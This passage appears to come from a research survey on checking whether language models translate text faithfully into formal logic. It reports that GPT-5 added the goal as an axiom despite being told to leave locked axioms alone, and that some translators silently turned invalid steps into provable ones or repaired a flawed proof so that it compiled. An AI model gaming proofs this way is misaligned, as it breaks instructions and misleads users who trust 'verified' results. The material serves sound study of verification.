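| GPT-5, told to prove "true" | 64.5 | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5, told to prove "false" | 69.5 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to prove "true" | 64.5 | 64.4 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to prove "false" | 69.5 | 71.8 | 67.7 |

The nudge lowered the rates by only 3 to 4 points. A model that forced a proof whenever asked for one would have rates near zero.

Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the translations in 124 cases where a proof led to a wrong answer, and it rated 95 of them faithful. (The paper's totals across all runs add up to 290 wrong answers, so the 124 probably exclude repeats.) They conclude that wrong answers rarely come from unfaithful translation.

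The 95 need some explanation, because a valid proof from a faithful translation can only reach conclusions that follow from the text. Either the problem is flawed or the judge missed an error, and both happened. Seven FOLIO problems have contradictory premises; in four of them, James both works and doesn't work in the lab. An eighth FOLIO problem has the wrong answer in the key. One Multi-LogiEval question is "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?", although the premises imply that Alex did not get sunburnt. Read as an if–then statement, it is true because its condition is false. The answer key is apparently based on reading it as a claim that both things happened, which is false.

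The remaining 29 translations were unfaithful. They made up 34.7% of the wrong proofs in the nudged condition (17 of 49) and 16.0% in the other two conditions combined (12 of 75). This is the best evidence in the single-pass results that pressure affects translation, but the numbers are small.

It is also debatable whether the nudged models were gaming anything. The most common error among the 29 was an axiom stating common knowledge that the text had left out, which accounted for 11 cases. Only two asserted the conclusion itself. Hinting that a literal translation may not be enough is close to inviting bridging assumptions, and a person given the same hint might well add some.

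Running each problem in both directions checks the translations without relying on the answer key, because a faithful translation of consistent premises can't prove both a statement and its negation. With the defective problems excluded, GPT-5 proved both on four FOLIO problems in the nudged condition and none in the directed condition, while DeepSeek-R1 proved both on none in either. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in one-pass translation but cautioned that their tests may have missed some. The tests mainly flag wrong or conflicting answers, so an unfaithful translation that reaches the right answer can easily pass.

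### A locked translation

Many systems separate translation from proof, partly to prevent a model from adjusting the axioms to suit the proof. Kim and colleagues also tested this separation. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the goal, with a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it received this translation and the original text, with instructions to replace the placeholder with a proof and leave the axioms and goal unchanged.

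GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of its 909 runs (about 12%). Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the problems were defective. Of the remaining 105, 59 asserted the conclusion itself, 17 stated common knowledge, 13 were invented and 12 made the axioms contradict each other. A consistency check would catch those 12 but miss most of the 59.

GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. It added them to 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in only some runs. On those 73, the runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without one. This suggests that the model added axioms as a fallback when it couldn't find a proof.

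The instructions left the model few alternatives. It could answer "Uncertain", but it still had to submit code with a finished proof, even if the axioms did not settle the question. It also could not go back and correct the translation. In the single-pass baseline, one of the worked examples showed a program that ended without a proof. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage design may itself have caused unfaithfulness.

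Separating the stages made the answers worse. In the baseline, GPT-5 gave a definite answer 13 times to FOLIO problems whose correct answer was "Uncertain". With two stages, it did so 90 times out of 207. DeepSeek-R1's count rose from 12 to 55, even though it altered the locked axioms in only two of its runs, so most of its errors must have come from the translations. The translations also varied between runs. One run translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person, and another as a statement about everyone.

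The two models' results apply differently to SMT systems. The "lock" in this experiment was only an instruction, and ordinary software found GPT-5's additions by comparing the two versions. In an SMT system, the solver does the proving and can't edit the program, so GPT-5's kind of fabrication could occur only if the model gets the program back for repairs after an error or an unwanted verdict, as in several of the systems described earlier. Comparing versions would expose it there too. It wouldn't expose DeepSeek-R1's kind of error, which happens before the solver runs, when there is no earlier version to compare.

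### Case 177: the medals in Tokyo

One FOLIO problem shows both kinds of error. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, which the passage places in Tokyo. With shorter names, the two models translated it like this:

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | wonInPlace(US, Tokyo) | won(US, lastGames) |
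| Goal | wonAtEvent(US, lastGames) | won(US, lastGames) |
| Second stage | Adds the goal as an axiom | Changes nothing |
| Answer | Uncertain | True |

The answer key has "True". GPT-5 kept the place and the event apart, as the text does, so its axioms do not entail the goal. Getting from one to the other takes a bridging rule:

∀c ∀e ∀p (heldIn(e, p) ∧ wonInPlace(c, p) → wonAtEvent(c, e))

In words, if an event took place somewhere and a country won the most medals there, the country won the most medals at that event. GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom instead of this rule, produced a valid proof, and then answered "Uncertain". Kim and colleagues interpret this answer as GPT-5 acknowledging that the added axiom was illegitimate. The proof was worthless because it assumed its own conclusion, but GPT-5's answer didn't rely on it.

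DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as a statement about the Games, which made it identical to the goal. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but chose it anyway. Its answer counted as correct, while GPT-5's counted as wrong.

DeepSeek-R1's reading is natural, since most people would take "in Tokyo" here to mean "at the Tokyo Games". But the formula merges what the text states with an inference about what it means, so readers of the program can't see that an inference was made. If DeepSeek-R1 had written out the bridging rule, readers could have examined it and found a weakness. Tokyo also hosted the 1964 Games, where the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States, so the rule would give the wrong winner for 1964 if the program mentioned those Games as well.

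A solver can help find such cases by testing each axiom alone against the negated goal. An unsat result would mean that the axiom entails the conclusion by itself. The test would flag both DeepSeek-R1's premise and GPT-5's addition. It would also flag cases where the text itself states the conclusion, so a person would still have to read the passage.

### What the judge missed

The language model that judged the translations missed the problem with DeepSeek-R1's premise. It also missed one in case 41, where DeepSeek-R1 formalized "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores. This reinterpretation is explicit in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text. The reasoning also leads to "Uncertain", but DeepSeek-R1 answered "True", and the correct answer was "False".

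Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had missed an error in six and flagged a harmless rewording in others. If it missed errors at the same rate among the 124 wrong proofs, about 15 more would be unfaithful, raising the total from 29 to about 44. This estimate is rough because the 50 cases also came from other parts of the experiment, and correcting for the judge's false alarms would lower the total.

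This kind of judging is still difficult for newer models. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 460 mathematical statements with Lean translations. The models had to match each statement to its translation phrase by phrase and mark every discrepancy. GPT-6 Astra was best at finding discrepancies, but it found all of them in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. This task is harder than giving one verdict on a whole translation, and mathematical statements depend more on context than FOLIO's short passages do. But given these results, replacing the judge with a current model is unlikely to solve the problem.

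### Translators that repair mistakes

Kim and colleagues' problems rarely contained mistakes for a model to correct. When a system uses formal logic to check someone's reasoning, the translation has to preserve any mistakes, or the checker can't find them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators preserve them.

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it invalid. Eight translators turned both versions into Lean statements, without proofs. Separate software then tried to prove or refute each statement. If an invalid step becomes a provable statement, the translator has changed its meaning, which they call silent correction. The method depends on the altered steps being invalid, and three language models judged that 97.8%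 of them were.

In one example, a number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and a step was altered to give 51 instead of the original 45. The translator Kimina had correctly declared x a real number when translating the original, but it declared x a natural number when translating the altered version and left the wrong result in place. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them, including 51. In an SMT program, the consistency check would have caught the contradiction.

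Four of the translators were small models trained specifically for the task, and all four silently corrected many steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, was generally also the most likely to make invalid ones provable. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean. The general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer silent corrections.

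When the researchers introduced the errors with simple text replacement instead of a language model, Goedel's rate rose by a further 9 to 11 percentage points on the three harder problem sets. They infer that crude errors are easier for a model to notice and repair. But text replacement sometimes leaves a statement true, as when it changes "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", and this may explain part of the rise.

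These translators didn't have to prove anything, so they could not have been reacting to a failed proof, as GPT-5 apparently was. If the training explanation is right, a model can learn a general tendency to write provable statements and apply it even when nobody asks for a proof.

A current general-purpose model can repair errors too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a short proof into Lean and return code that compiles. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The written proof instead used (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. It could not have met both parts of the request, because a faithful translation of the wrong proof would not compile. A user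 who concluded from the successful check that the written proof was correct would be mistaken, even though the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, where some bounds in the written paper are stronger than the corresponding bounds in Lean. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't confirm the steps in the paper that state the stronger bounds. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that those steps are wrong.

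### Training models to use Z3

Whether training encourages gaming also matters for SMT, because researchers now train models on successful solver runs. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes from some of the researchers behind Proof of Thought. They had a teacher model solve problems with SMT-LIB and Z3, kept the attempts that reached the right answer through a program that ran, was not trivial and reflected the content of the problem, and trained smaller models on these. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0% across 37 test sets.

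Proof of Thought treated sat as "yes", but Ganguly and colleagues' later method instead tests entailment by refutation and requires the axioms to be consistent. A consistent program with a fabricated axiom would still pass. The method also scores how much of the problem's content appears in the program, but an extra axiom does not necessarily lower that score. Ganguly and colleagues did not measure gaming, and they write that "no automatic check can certify meaning preservation".

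### Accident or intent

The critic on Hacker News asked whether a model might add unsound rules, by accident or deliberately, to achieve its goal. Kim and colleagues' results don't fit neatly into either category. GPT-5's additions at the second stage were not slips like a mistyped number, because it had been told to leave the axioms alone and its most common addition was exactly the statement it had to prove. But adding an axiom to complete the required code is different from trying to present a false proof as valid. In case 177, GPT-5 rejected its own proof in the final answer. The paper doesn't break down the 107 cases by final answer, so it is unclear how often this happened.

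In cases 177 and 41, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts contain remarks about the shift in meaning before the model commits to it, so the shift was not an oversight. The remarks don't establish that the model chose the reading because it made the proof easy. It may have considered the reading more natural, which is defensible in case 177. These are also two selected cases, and the study doesn't count how many reasoning texts contain such remarks. The models that wrote their answers into puzzle programs pose a similar difficulty.

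A model can be consistently biased towards one conclusion without having a goal. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, built puzzles about twelve laboratories, some of which had recorded all increases as decreases and vice versa. The best solution satisfied 23 of 24 constraints. A rival solution satisfied 22 but better matched what biologists would expect. Claude Opus 5 found the best solution in 96% of cases when the constraints were written as formulas. When the same constraints were written as laboratory reports in prose, the model found the best solution in 27% of cases and chose the rival in 71%. After the researchers rewrote the reports so that biology no longer favoured the rival, the model found the best solution in 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol was much less sensitive to the change.

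Nobody asked Claude to support the expected biology, and the prompt offered no reward for it. Zeevi and colleagues saw only the final answers, so they can't tell whether the model misread the reports or reasoned badly about them. They point out that following the constraints more strictly is not necessarily better science. Still, a model that expects a certain conclusion could write axioms that favor it, which would look like gaming under the outcome-based definition.

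Counting both the errors that create proofs and the errors that block them would reveal more than the reasoning texts do. Careless errors should often block proofs that a faithful translation would allow, as well as create proofs that it would not. If only the errors that create proofs became more common under pressure, carelessness would be a poor explanation. Kim and colleagues' nudged condition partly tests this, but they classified only the translations behind wrong proofs, not those behind proofs that failed. They also tested only two models, both from 2025.

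## How well people check formal rules by reading them

Neither the solver nor a second language model reliably catches an unfaithful line, so the remaining safeguard is a person who reads the program. Proof of Thought's designers wanted people without training in logic to be able to do this. Researchers who control robots with formal rules have long assumed that people can understand such rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. None had tested it on anyone but the authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment.

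### Judging a robot's rules

STL stands for signal temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "always" and F means "at some point", each within a range of time steps. In a simplified game of capture the flag, a robot might have these rules:

G[0,30] (distance to opponent > 1)

F[0,30] (distance to flag = 0)

A set of rules is valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. In one set, the robot must stay more than one space away from its opponent for the first 30 steps and must reach the flag at some point in that time. Without the first rule, some of the permitted plans would still win, but others would run into the opponent, so the set would be invalid.

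The 62 participants came from MIT's pool of volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. After a tutorial with practice questions, each person judged 30 sets of rules and earned money for every correct answer. For each set, they could answer that the rules are valid, that no plan can satisfy them, or that some plan satisfies them but loses.

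On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid. Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The hasty author made the same mistake with Ana's kettle by treating `sat` as proof. This mistake is more dangerous for a reviewer than rejecting valid rules, because it lets faulty rules through.

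Experience with formal methods helped only a little. The 13 participants who had it were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also compared showing the rules as formulas, as indented English text and as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the main difficulty, and showing users an English version of each formula may help them less than they think.

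Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *STL*, tried making people work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to draw three winning plans before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". Software told half of this group whether their plans obeyed the rules. Those with and without this feedback spent 36 to 40 minutes on the task and scored 66% and 67%, while participants who only read the rules spent 20 minutes and scored 62%. The difference in scores is not significant, but with about 15 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Scores were higher than in the first experiment at least partly because there were only two possible answers.

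The examples people drew help explain why the exercise achieved so little. Among those who got no feedback, people who wrongly approved a faulty set of rules were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected one. They understood the rules well enough to find ways for the robot to win, but didn't notice that it could also lose while following them. One participant reported a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. A solver does much the same when it assumes the negated goal and searches for a model.

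### Reading and writing single formulas

People do better when they only have to understand one formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL. They began after attending a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing this logic and the audience, some of whom knew it, didn't notice. In three surveys, they asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

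| Wrong answers | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

People made errors about half as often when reading formulas as when writing them. This favours having a language model write the formulas and a person read them. But small error rates add up over a whole program. If a reader had a 5% chance of misunderstanding each formula, independently, the chance of misunderstanding at least one in a program of twenty would be 64%. The error rates in the table are higher than 5%, though they probably overstate the problem, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed many misconceptions in an earlier round.

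In linear temporal logic, "red until green" requires that green eventually comes on, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 showed signs of believing that it might never come on. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues have since built a tutoring system around such misunderstandings, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025).

There is far more data on translation into ordinary logic, because an automatic grading system has collected students' homework for years. *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic* (Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues, 2008) analysed one exercise with twenty English sentences, for which 11,925 students had submitted 148,681 wrong translations. *Student Translations of Natural Language into Logic* (Barker-Plummer, Cox and Dale, 2011) released a larger collection of over 4.5 million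 translations. The 604,000 wrong ones mentioned earlier make up about 13% of that collection.

These were the commonest errors in the 2008 study:

| Error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implication reversed | 25.9% | B → A instead of A → B |
| Two-way condition instead of one-way | 18.1% | A ↔ B instead of A → B |
| One-way condition instead of two-way | 11.7% | A → B instead of A ↔ B |
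| Wrong or missing grouping | 10.4% | (¬A) ∨ B instead of ¬(A ∨ B) |
| Negation error | 9.2% | A instead of ¬A |

The wording of the sentence greatly affected which mistakes people made. "If a is a tetrahedron then it is in front of d" and "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b" have the same logical form, but the two-way condition accounted for 12% of the wrong answers to the first and 58% of those to the second. Barker-Plummer and colleagues point out that everyday conditionals often do work both ways. For example, someone who offers you lunch if you read a paper is hinting that you won't get lunch otherwise. The same habit makes it natural to read the shop's 30-day policy as "only within 30 days".

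These students were writing formulas rather than checking them, but a reviewer with the same misunderstanding would probably approve the wrong formula and might object to the right one.

### Five faults that are easy to miss

The fragments below show how such faults could look in SMT-LIB. Z3 accepts all of them, given suitable declarations. The comments give the sentences that the formulas are supposed to translate. The last example comes from a programming task, and the others come from a longer version of the shop's policy.

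A reversed implication is easy to overlook because SMT-LIB writes the arrow before both conditions instead of between them:

```
; a repair is free only if the customer has the receipt
(assert (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (has-receipt x) (free-repair x))))
```

The policy makes a receipt necessary for a free repair, but the formula makes it sufficient. Z3 would prove that a ten-year-old toaster qualifies for a free repair if its owner had kept the receipt. A reader who takes "only if" to mean "if and only if" would find nothing wrong with the formula.

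In the next fragment, the fault lies in how much of the rule the quantifier covers:

```
; if the customer returns every item, the shop refunds delivery
(assert (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (returned x) delivery-refunded)))
```

Suppose that the items are those in a single order. According to this formula, returning any one of them is enough to get the delivery charge back, because the rule applies to each item separately. In the faithful version, "for all" covers only the condition:

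```
(assert (=> (forall ((x Item)) (returned x))
  delivery-refunded))
```

The two versions contain the same names and operators. Only the order and the brackets differ, and neither version looks odd on its own. The students' exercise had no quantifiers, so their grouping errors show only that people make similar mistakes with simpler formulas.

Names cause a different kind of trouble, since readers understand them and the solver doesn't:

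```
; verified purchases have a two-year guarantee
(assert (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (has-order-number x) (verified-purchase x))))
(assert (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (verified-purchase x) (guaranteed x))))
```

The name `verified-purchase` suggests that someone checked the shop's records, but the axioms require only an order number, which a customer could make up. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language unrelated to Z3. When formulas referred to real things, these readers fell back on informal reasoning about those things. Operator names can mislead too. Greenman and colleagues found that students misunderstood an operator called `after` because of the word's everyday meaning. The course later renamed it `next_state`, which seems to have helped.

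A number can also look more authoritative than it is:

```
; the shop refunds faulty items if the customer
; reports the fault within a reasonable time
(assert (forall ((x Item))
  (=> (and (faulty x) (<= (days-to-report x) 14))
      (refunded x))))
```

The policy doesn't define a reasonable time. The model may have taken 14 days from consumer law or another shop's policy, or made it up. In the formula, it looks the same as the 30 days the policy does state. A reader can search a one-page policy for "14" in a few seconds, but in a long manual the search might turn up a 14 that belongs to a different rule. It would help if each line came with its source, as in two systems discussed later.

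The hardest fault to find is a missing rule, like the one about denouncing in the Pelosi program, because it leaves nothing on the page to notice. *claimcheck*, a benchmark and tool for comparing specifications with requirements, opens with such a case. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a program that should sort a list. In SMT-LIB, with `n` for the length of the output and `(out i)` for the number at position `i`, the goal might look like this:

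```
; goal: the program sorts the list
(forall ((i Int) (j Int))
  (=> (and (<= 0 i) (< i j) (< j n))
      (<= (out i) (out j))))
```

Suppose a formal specification of sorting requires only that no number in the output is larger than a later one. Every sorted list meets this requirement, but so does an empty list, so a program that discards its input and returns nothing would satisfy the specification. The missing rule is that the output must contain the same items as the input. People who know what sorting means may not notice that this rule is missing, because they already assume it.

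### Rules that a language model wrote

None of the experiments with human readers used SMT programs. Temporal logic is probably harder to read than SMT programs in one respect, because the reader has to imagine events over many steps. But the robot experiments were easier in another respect, because their rule sets contained at most 97 symbols, and a program with a few dozen facts and rules would be much longer. The participants also had no source text to compare the rules with. Their task resembles judging whether a program as a whole settles the user's question, while Greenman and colleagues' reading task is closer to checking a program line by line. Trained people can disagree even when checking line by line, as the two annotators in the contract study did on about a fifth of the cases.

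There is also little evidence on how people react when software reports that a result is "verified". In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), students worked on verification tasks with ChatGPT and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Seven reported trusting ChatGPT. Two of them said this was because Dafny could check its suggestions, which is sensible as long as the specification is right. Another was tired, got code quickly and "strongly trusted" it. These few students' own accounts don't establish that a "verified" label makes people less careful.

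Such carelessness would matter because the specification can contain the same mistake as the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested language models on writing specifications for programs, some of which were incorrect. Most of the resulting failures were harmless because the incorrect program did not pass. When one did pass, the model had more often written a specification that followed the faulty code than one that was merely too weak, and a user would see a successful verification either way. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 against 12 in one set of tests and 21 against 13 in another.

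These findings are a reason not to trust a program just because people can read it, but they don't show that an answer in prose would be safer, because none of the experiments gave people the same argument in both forms. A model answering in prose might write that the customer reported the fault promptly and will therefore get a refund. It would have had to decide what counts as prompt, but the answer wouldn't show what limit it used. The SMT program states the 14-day limit, so anyone can question it, and the shopkeeper can change the number without changing the other rules.

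*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) used language models to turn questions into specifications with named properties, and found that errors could be traced to particular properties. Models were useful for flagging suspicious specifications but unreliable as final judges, so the paper recommends that people identify the errors and the model repairs them. This should work better for a wrong number than for a missing rule, which may have no property of its own to inspect.

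Reviewers might also do better if they were shown several specifications and asked which one is right. Siu and colleagues propose this to counter the tendency to approve whatever is in front of them. They also suggest learning from the training of auditors and lawyers, whose work involves finding ways people break rules. They haven't tested either idea, but a shopkeeper who saw both versions of the receipt rule side by side would at least have to ask how they differ.

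## Testing a translation with examples and with round trips

People often approve faulty rules when they check them by reading, and language models acting as judges miss errors too. Two automatic tests therefore give more of the checking to the solver. In the first, the model describes concrete situations, and the solver checks whether the formula handles them correctly. In the second, the model translates the formula back into English and formalizes that English again, and the solver compares the two formulas.

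### Situations that a rule should allow or forbid

Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, presented the example-based test at the IJCAI conference. They compare it to school algebra, where pupils try out a few cases to see whether an equation makes sense. The method works on self-contained puzzles and has these steps:

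1. The language model writes a program for Z3 in labelled segments, one for each constraint, under a comment that states the constraint in English.
2. Z3 runs the program to get an answer.
3. For each comment, the model describes one situation that satisfies the constraint and one that violates it, and writes both as formulas.
4. Z3 tests each constraint separately. The constraint and the satisfying situation together should be sat, and the constraint and the violating situation should be unsat.
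5. If every constraint passes, the program gives exactly one answer and no formula is trivially true, the system marks the answer as verified. Otherwise it tries repairs and new programs. If none of them passes, it returns an answer without the mark.

One of their puzzles is an LSAT game about six technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs. A condition states that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. The faulty translation uses "some" where it needs "all". In SMT-LIB, the two versions could look like this:

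```
; wrong: there is some type that they don't both repair
(assert (exists ((m Machine))
  (not (and (repairs Stacy m) (repairs Yolanda m)))))

; right: there is no type that they both repair
(assert (forall ((m Machine))
  (not (and (repairs Stacy m) (repairs Yolanda m)))))
```

| Situation | Expected | Wrong formula | Right formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacy repairs radios, Yolanda repairs televisions | sat | sat | sat |
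| Both repair televisions | unsat | **sat** | unsat |

The wrong formula fails because it lets both Stacy and Yolanda repair televisions. In the full puzzle, the other conditions imply that Yolanda does not repair radios, so the wrong formula is true whatever Stacy repairs. As a result, three of the five answer options are possible instead of one. Requiring a single answer would catch this program too, but the failed example also shows which constraint to fix.

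Satisfying situations catch the opposite error, a formula that forbids too much. The FOLIO dataset contains the premise that Marvin "cannot be from Earth and from Mars", but the dataset's formalization means he is from neither. A situation in which Marvin is from Earth but not Mars would expose the mistake.

### How reliable the mark is

Raza and Milic-Frayling tested the method with GPT-4 on five sets of problems. The figures in brackets apply after they corrected mistakes in the answer keys:

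| % | Accuracy of Logic-LM | Accuracy with example tests | Answers marked as verified | Correct among those marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT games | 43.0 | 71.3 | 21.7 | 94.0 (100) |
| FOLIO | 78.9 | 80.9 | 25.0 | 98.0 (100) |
| Ordering puzzles | 87.6 | 89.7 | 43.7 | 100 |
| ProntoQA | 83.2 | 100 | 66.0 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 79.7 | 98.0 | 75.2 | 98.7 (100) |

The percentages imply about 1,013 marked answers, of which ten disagreed with the answer key. The researchers concluded that the key was wrong in all ten cases, and they confirmed this for the three LSAT questions by checking the original exam. They describe no similar check of marked answers that agreed with the key, so a few errors may remain. The LSAT games had only about 50 marked answers, and getting all 50 right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

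A missing mark is much less informative, since about 65% of the unmarked LSAT answers were also correct. In a sample of 30 failed verifications, the program was wrong in 23, but a wrong program can still give the right answer.

The tests account for only part of the higher accuracy. Without repairs or repeated attempts, the system scored 55.7% on the LSAT games, 12.7 points above Logic-LM. The researchers attribute this part of the gain to other improvements, such as writing the code one constraint at a time.

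With the weaker GPT-3.5, the system marked none of the LSAT answers and at most 16.2% of the answers in any other set. The mark was still fairly reliable, with 5 errors among about 121 marked answers. Two of these errors came from constraints that the problem did not contain. In another, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the program and the example, so the two agreed.

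The remaining two errors arose because the examples didn't cover enough. In one, the program used a single predicate for "nice" and "kind", and no example described somebody who was one but not the other. The rule about repairs and receipts from the previous section shows how easily this can happen. A repair is free only if the customer has the receipt, which leaves four possible situations:

| Situation | Policy | Reversed formula | "If and only if" formula |
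|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt, free repair | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Receipt, no free repair | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| No receipt, free repair | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| No receipt, no free repair | allowed | allowed | allowed |

A model would probably choose the first row as its satisfying example, and the third row is the only possible violating example. These two examples rule out the reversed formula, but ruling out the "if and only if" formula, which was among the students' most common errors, requires the second row.

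Raza and Milic-Frayling's prompt for the model contains a similar mistake. In a worked example, the answer option is that Stacy, Wim and Zane repair televisions, but the code lists Wim twice and omits Zane. Only a violating example in which Zane does not repair televisions would reveal the mistake.

More examples would help with such gaps, and for a rule with only a few true-or-false conditions, software could go through every combination. Someone who understands the rule would still have to supply the expected verdicts.

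### From formula to English and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, avoid the need to choose examples. Their method takes one rule at a time:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula, A.
2. In a new session, the model translates A into English without seeing the original rule.
3. In another new session, the model translates this English into a formula, B.
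4. Z3 tests whether A and B are equivalent. If they are, the rule passes.
5. If not, a language model compares both texts and both formulas and identifies the earliest step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, repeats the later ones and tests again, up to three times.

To test equivalence, the software asserts that A and B differ. Suppose that "within 30 days" comes back from the round trip as "in less than 30 days":

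```
(assert (not (=
  (forall ((x Item)) (=> (<= (days x) 30) (refunded x)))    ; A
  (forall ((x Item)) (=> (<  (days x) 30) (refunded x)))))) ; B
(check-sat)  ; sat: A and B differ
```

Z3 can also find a case where the formulas have different truth values, here an item returned after exactly 30 days without a refund. An unsat result would prove that no such case exists.

Both formulas have to use the same vocabulary, because Z3 would treat `refunded` and `gets-money-back` as unrelated. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing formalizations is a well-defined problem only once someone fixes what the symbols mean. To keep the vocabulary consistent, Amrollahi and colleagues supplied a list of permitted predicates for each area of law, which they drafted by hand and extended with a language model.

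They tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of rules for which A and B were equivalent:

| | No repair | Start again from the rule | Repair the diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
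| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

With GPT, targeted repair did worse than starting again because GPT's diagnoses were poor. The prompt instructed the model to examine the steps in order and stop at the first mismatch, and GPT identified the first step as the mismatch in 83% of traffic diagnoses and 97% of wildlife diagnoses. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT did everything else, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

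### What agreement between the formulas measures

The percentages in the table don't measure how often translations are faithful, because the equivalence test doesn't use the original rule. If the model makes a clean mistake in formula A, such as leaving out a condition, the English version of A will leave it out too, and so will formula B. Amrollahi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, but it should be the normal result of a clean mistake. If steps 2 and 3 worked perfectly, every formula would pass, whether or not it was faithful.

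The test can still be useful if the rules that a model misreads are also hard to translate back and forth. There is some evidence that they are. The researchers had a small language model compare each original rule with the English version of formula A. Before any repairs, it judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 15.1% of the rules that passed the equivalence test and 24.1% of those that failed. Repair increased the number of passes across the four combinations of model and legal code from 258 to 378 out of 453, and the rate among those that passed was still 15.1%. So repair doesn't seem to have made the passing translations less faithful, although this comparison is a noisy measure for legal texts.

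One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the test. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and 1 had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors. The formulas that passed were faithful more often, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The 8 faithful formulas that failed also suggest that the test rejects many good formulas, which fits Claude's own diagnoses. In more than half of them, Claude attributed the failure to the final step, after the model had already written formula A.

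*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual operator manuals, describes a related problem in machine translation, where a bad translation can produce a perfect back-translation because the backward system infers what the source must have meant. The study also cites an experiment with 52 users in which back-translation raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations.

### Comparing the English with the requirement

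*claimcheck* also translates a formal specification back into English, but then compares the English with the original requirement. One language model writes the English description without seeing the requirement, and a separate model decides whether the two texts state the same guarantees. *claimcheck* does not formalize the English again or use a solver to test equivalence.

In one of Amster and colleagues' examples, a program should remove the first element of a list, but the specification has it remove the last. A model describes the specification in plain English, and the judge detects that the description doesn't match the requirement. The describing model must not have access to the requirement, because it might then describe what the specification should contain. When the researchers gave it the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the tool detected fell by 6.0 to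 8.8 percentage points.

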